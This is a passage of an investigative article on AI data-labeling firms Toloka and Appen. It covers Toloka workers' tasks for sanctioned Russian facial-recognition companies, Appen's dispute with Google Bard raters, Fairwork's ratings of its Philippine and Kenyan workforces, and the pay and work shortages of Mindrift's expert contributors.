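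This argument is probably too strong. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved by trial and error, without human solutions to copy. Kolln's account doesn't obviously cover that kind of learning, although Appen sells RL environments designed for it. Appen also offers synthetic data and language models as judges, according to its web page *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models*. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that developers need people to choose the problems, decide what counts as success and check what models produce.

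Appen's case is strongest where the internet has little suitable data. Few websites show a person's hands folding a shirt with every movement labeled, and many languages have far less recorded speech than English. Appen has long experience with speech, and its robotics work suits labelers without doctorates.

Kolln also says that demand for human data grows as companies deploy more AI models. His presentation cited a $740 billion digital advertising market, up to $4.4 trillion a year in potential value from AI in business, and a robotics market that could reach $100 billion by the early 2030s. These figures show where companies might use AI but give little idea of how much they would spend on training data. Appen Global's revenue fell by a fifth in 2025, while the use of AI was growing fast. The newer rivals grew quickly over the same period, so Kolln may well be right that demand for human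 data is growing, even if Appen Global gets little of it.

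## What did investigators find about the firms' workers and clients?

Megorskaya and Kolln both say that AI will continue to need people. Since 2023, journalists, a union and a research project based at Oxford have investigated how the two firms treat their workers and who receives the work. Most of their findings concern ordinary workers. There is much less evidence about experts, and nearly all of it is about Toloka.

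### Toloka and Moscow's facial recognition

In March 2024, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* showed that Toloka's workers had helped train facial recognition software for two Russian companies, NTechLab and Tevian. Both companies supplied Moscow's surveillance system, which scans faces in public places for matches with a watchlist. The EU imposed sanctions on both in July 2023 for contributing to the detention of protesters.

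Reporters at The Bureau of Investigative Journalism began with the workers' forums. People who earn pennies per task swap tips on Facebook and post how-to videos on YouTube that show what the tasks look like. Toloka's platform also showed which company had commissioned each task, according to the Bureau's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024).

Some tasks collected photographs of workers' faces. One offered Black, Latino or Asian workers $0.50 for five photographs, probably because facial recognition tends to do worse on faces that are scarce in its training data. Another asked workers for a selfie beside a printed photograph of their own face, presumably to train software to tell a live face from a picture. In other tasks, workers drew boxes around bodies in a security-camera still of a girls' dance class, or watched street footage and described what people were doing.

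Workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh did tasks for one or the other of the companies. They could often see the client's name but learned little about the purpose of the tasks, and most people wouldn't recognize the name Tevian. One Indian worker was worried to hear that his tasks for NTechLab might have contributed to political surveillance. The reporters didn't trace any worker's labels to a particular arrest, which would be very hard to do.

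EU companies are not allowed to provide services to NTechLab or Tevian or take their money, so the legal question is whether Toloka kept serving them after July 2023. The evidence is better for NTechLab. A worker uploaded a screen recording of a task to YouTube that September, and it briefly shows news headlines from September 4. The only evidence for Tevian is a screenshot posted in December 2023, which may have been old by then.

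Three companies ran Toloka at the time, one each in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Russia. Toloka replied that NTechLab and Tevian had their contract with the Russian one, Toloka RU LLC, and that its Swiss, EU and US companies had never served or received money from either. It called the amount of work during the "transition period" immaterial. This seems to concede that some work continued after the sanctions, because Toloka only began moving Russian clients to a separate site, Yandex Tasks, in December 2023. Yandex's Dutch parent gave a similar answer about the contract, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch-based co. helps Russia develop facial recognition software* (2024). The reporters left open whether the parent was responsible for what its Russian subsidiary did.

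Megorskaya's company and Toloka's Russian operations have had different owners since the sale of Yandex's Russian businesses in July 2024. The sale doesn't affect whether the earlier work was lawful. NTechLab probably kept its supplier after the sale, since Yandex's Russian arm confirmed in March 2024 that it was still working with NTechLab.

### The Google raters

Appen's dispute with the people who rated Google's products peaked in 2023, before Kolln became chief executive. Google had said in 2019 that its contractors should pay at least $15 an hour, but Appen's raters said they earned less. Their pay rose to between $14 and $14.50 in January 2023, according to NBC Philadelphia. After rallies on both US coasts, Appen promised $15 by the end of the year. *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested* (Alba, 2023) reported the Alphabet Workers Union's estimate that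 as many as 5,000 people would benefit. Google said that its suppliers decided pay and conditions.

The raters also complained about the work itself. Some had as little as three minutes to check an answer from Google's chatbot, Bard, on subjects they had no training in, according to *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023). One example in their instructions concerned the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Under the guidelines, judging helpfulness did not require "a rigorous fact check". These conditions are close to those in which people approve convincing wrong answers. Google replied that some raters may have been judging tone or presentation instead of accuracy, and that ratings don't directly change what its models produce.

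In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, one of the raters, warned Congress that the pace of the work could make Bard "dangerous". On May 31 Appen dismissed him and five colleagues, citing "business conditions", although the six said they had just received emails offering bonuses for longer hours. The union alleged illegal retaliation. On June 23 Appen told the six it would reinstate them with back pay, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023).

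The reinstatement doesn't establish that the dismissals were illegal. The union, not the government, brought the charge, which named Google and Appen as joint employers. The National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such complaints, still listed the case as open in April 2025 on its docket, *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023).

If the promised raise arrived at the end of 2023, raters had less than three months at $15 before Google's contract with Appen ended. At least 2,000 people in the US and Canada faced losing their work without severance pay, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024).

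### Appen's office in the Philippines

Fairwork (2025), a project based in Oxford and Berlin that scores employers out of 10, published the most thorough outside study of Appen's workplaces in December 2025. It covers the company's office in Imus, near Manila, while Kolln was in charge. About 1,400 people there label data and moderate content as employees, not freelancers.

Appen agreed to the study, hosted a visit and provided policies and sample contracts. The researchers interviewed 14 workers and surveyed 129, about 9% of the office's workers. These people volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for the whole office. Fairwork gives a point only if it sees enough evidence, so a missing point doesn't always show that the firm fell short.

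Appen scored 4. It earned one point for paying the minimum wage, two for fair management and one for giving workers a collective voice, but none for working conditions or contracts.

Basic pay was about 644 pesos ($11) a day, 15% above the regional minimum wage. Allowances brought it to 743 pesos, or 65% of the 1,146 pesos that the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research group, considered a living wage. Appen objected that this figure was meant for a family. IBON advised Fairwork to apply it to each worker but publishes it as a "family living wage", so the objection has some merit. Two people on Appen's pay would together earn more than this amount, but a single parent would not. In the survey, 57% of respondents worried about their living costs most of the time or always, and 5% never did.

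On some projects, workers had to log eight hours of "tool time", the time spent submitting tasks. Idle time began to build up after two minutes without activity. One woman told the researchers that she and her colleagues click each other's mice so they can go to the toilet.

Contracts lasted only as long as the client's project. If the client sent less work, Appen could put people on "mandatory time off" without pay. Managers said this usually lasted no more than a week, while one worker reported months. Nearly half of those surveyed had worked there for three years or more, but Appen didn't offer them permanent contracts. Workers therefore bear part of the cost of the sudden changes in client spending that make Appen's revenue so uneven.

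Appen made 15 changes during the assessment. Some content moderators described images that stayed with them after work. Appen gave moderators ten extra days of paid leave a year, regular mental health check-ins, and counseling that continues for two weeks after they leave the job. The union federation UNI Global recommends 24 months. Appen also stopped using the monitoring program Time Doctor, dropped a clause that allowed it to record union membership, and set up a monthly forum with elected leaders. None of the 15 changes raised basic pay or lengthened contracts. Managers described permanent contracts and paid leave for first-year workers as near-term goals.

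### Appen's crowd in Kenya

Fairwork (2025) had rated working conditions for Appen's freelancers that May, in *Fairwork Cloudwork Ratings 2025*. Under somewhat different criteria, it gave Appen 3 out of 10, with no points for pay. Upwork scored 1 and Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 0. Toloka wasn't among the 16 platforms rated.

In June 2025, data labelers in Nairobi told the Australian program *7News Spotlight* that Appen had asked them to supply photographs of children for a few cents. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia* (2025) describes the workers' claims as allegations of modern slavery. The claims rest mainly on the workers' accounts, and Appen disputed several of them.

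Appen said that it requires informed consent for image projects and deletes the data after delivery, but it didn't explain what form the consent takes. It also said that it pays at least $2 an hour in Kenya, where the legal minimum is $0.73. But Appen pays by the task, and the program reported that the company couldn't clarify how it could guarantee an hourly rate.

Appen also denied locking a worker out of an account for talking to the program, and listed the dates when the worker had logged in. The list has a gap of about nine weeks between March 25 and May 30, 2025, so the worker could have been locked out during that time, but may also not have tried to log in.

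Appen said confidentiality agreements prevented it from naming its clients. The following February, the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reported that Appen had held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, which workers might want to know. One contract, worth $145,000, was for language data connected with a spy plane. Under another, Appen supplied recorded Somali telephone conversations for speech recognition.

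Appen hired Somali speakers in Kenya, including a man who transcribed recordings in a refugee camp. He and his friends used to wonder what the recordings were for. The reporters couldn't connect his tasks to a military contract, and some Appen managers didn't know how clients would use the data. Appen did not comment. The contracts date from before Kolln became chief executive, but the company continued to withhold clients' names under him.

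### Experts and ordinary workers

The table compares experts with the general crowd, using evidence from 2025 and 2026. Toloka's expert site, Mindrift, now offers both kinds of work.

| | Pay | Supply of work | Knowledge of the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toloka's experts | $60–100 or more an hour advertised | Some wait weeks or months | No clear evidence |
| Toloka's general crowd | $5–15 an hour advertised for recording videos | No independent evidence | No evidence since the move to Mindrift |
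| Appen's experts | No independent evidence | No independent evidence | No independent evidence |
| Appen's general crowd | At least $2 an hour in Kenya, according to Appen | Fairwork credited steps to limit competition for work | Appen withholds names |

The expert rates come from Mindrift's *Get paid to train AI*, which also advertises entry-level work at $15–30 an hour. These are advertised rates, and Mindrift adjusts pay to the local cost of living, so an expert in Nairobi may well be offered less than one in New York. Mindrift also pays for accepted tasks, not hours. A lawyer who gets six hours of work in a month at $80 an hour earns $480, less than the $680 someone earns by rating chatbot answers for 40 hours at $17.

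The supply of work therefore matters as much as the pay rate, and Mindrift's experts have complained about shortages. In *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025), the journalists Arends and Cleary describe people who passed the entry tests and then went weeks or months without a task. A South African contributor recalled workers racing to post elephant emojis to claim a place on a project called Elephant. A Nigerian contributor spent nearly three months on tests and waited another month for work. Mindrift later blocked her account for breaking a rule it never identified, and she says she lost about $140.

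Meanwhile, Mindrift kept recruiting. Arends and Cleary counted more than 5,770 of its job advertisements between March and July 2025, but only 238 different titles. When they grouped the advertisements by identical requirements and descriptions, they found 144 distinct roles, according to GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*. Mindrift said it advertises the same role in many regions because its freelancers can live anywhere, and that it needs a large pool because most of them work only a few hours a week.

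Researchers interviewed by the journalists suspect that another motive is to impress clients and investors with the size of the workforce. The advertisements can't show what Mindrift intended, but a large pool helps Toloka staff projects quickly, while the people in it have to wait for work. The advertised pay for Toloka's experts is higher than for simple tasks, but they still face the uncertainty of crowd work.

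None of these investigations compared the general crowd's conditions before and after either firm turned to expert data, so we don't know whether the crowd is better or worse off. The older kind of work has survived. Toloka has moved its general tasks to Mindrift, where people without special skills can still judge search results and sort content, according to Mindrift's *Get paid for the tasks shaping AI*. They can take tests to qualify for better-paid projects, but there are no figures for how many succeed. At Appen, the slow growth in payments to freelancers suggests that the crowd has shared little in the company's recovery.

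There is also no evidence on whether Mindrift tells its experts or its general workers who ordered a project. A code name like Elephant suggests that it sometimes doesn't. In that case, its workers know less about who they work for than Toloka's crowd did in 2023, when a worker could see NTechLab's name and look it up.
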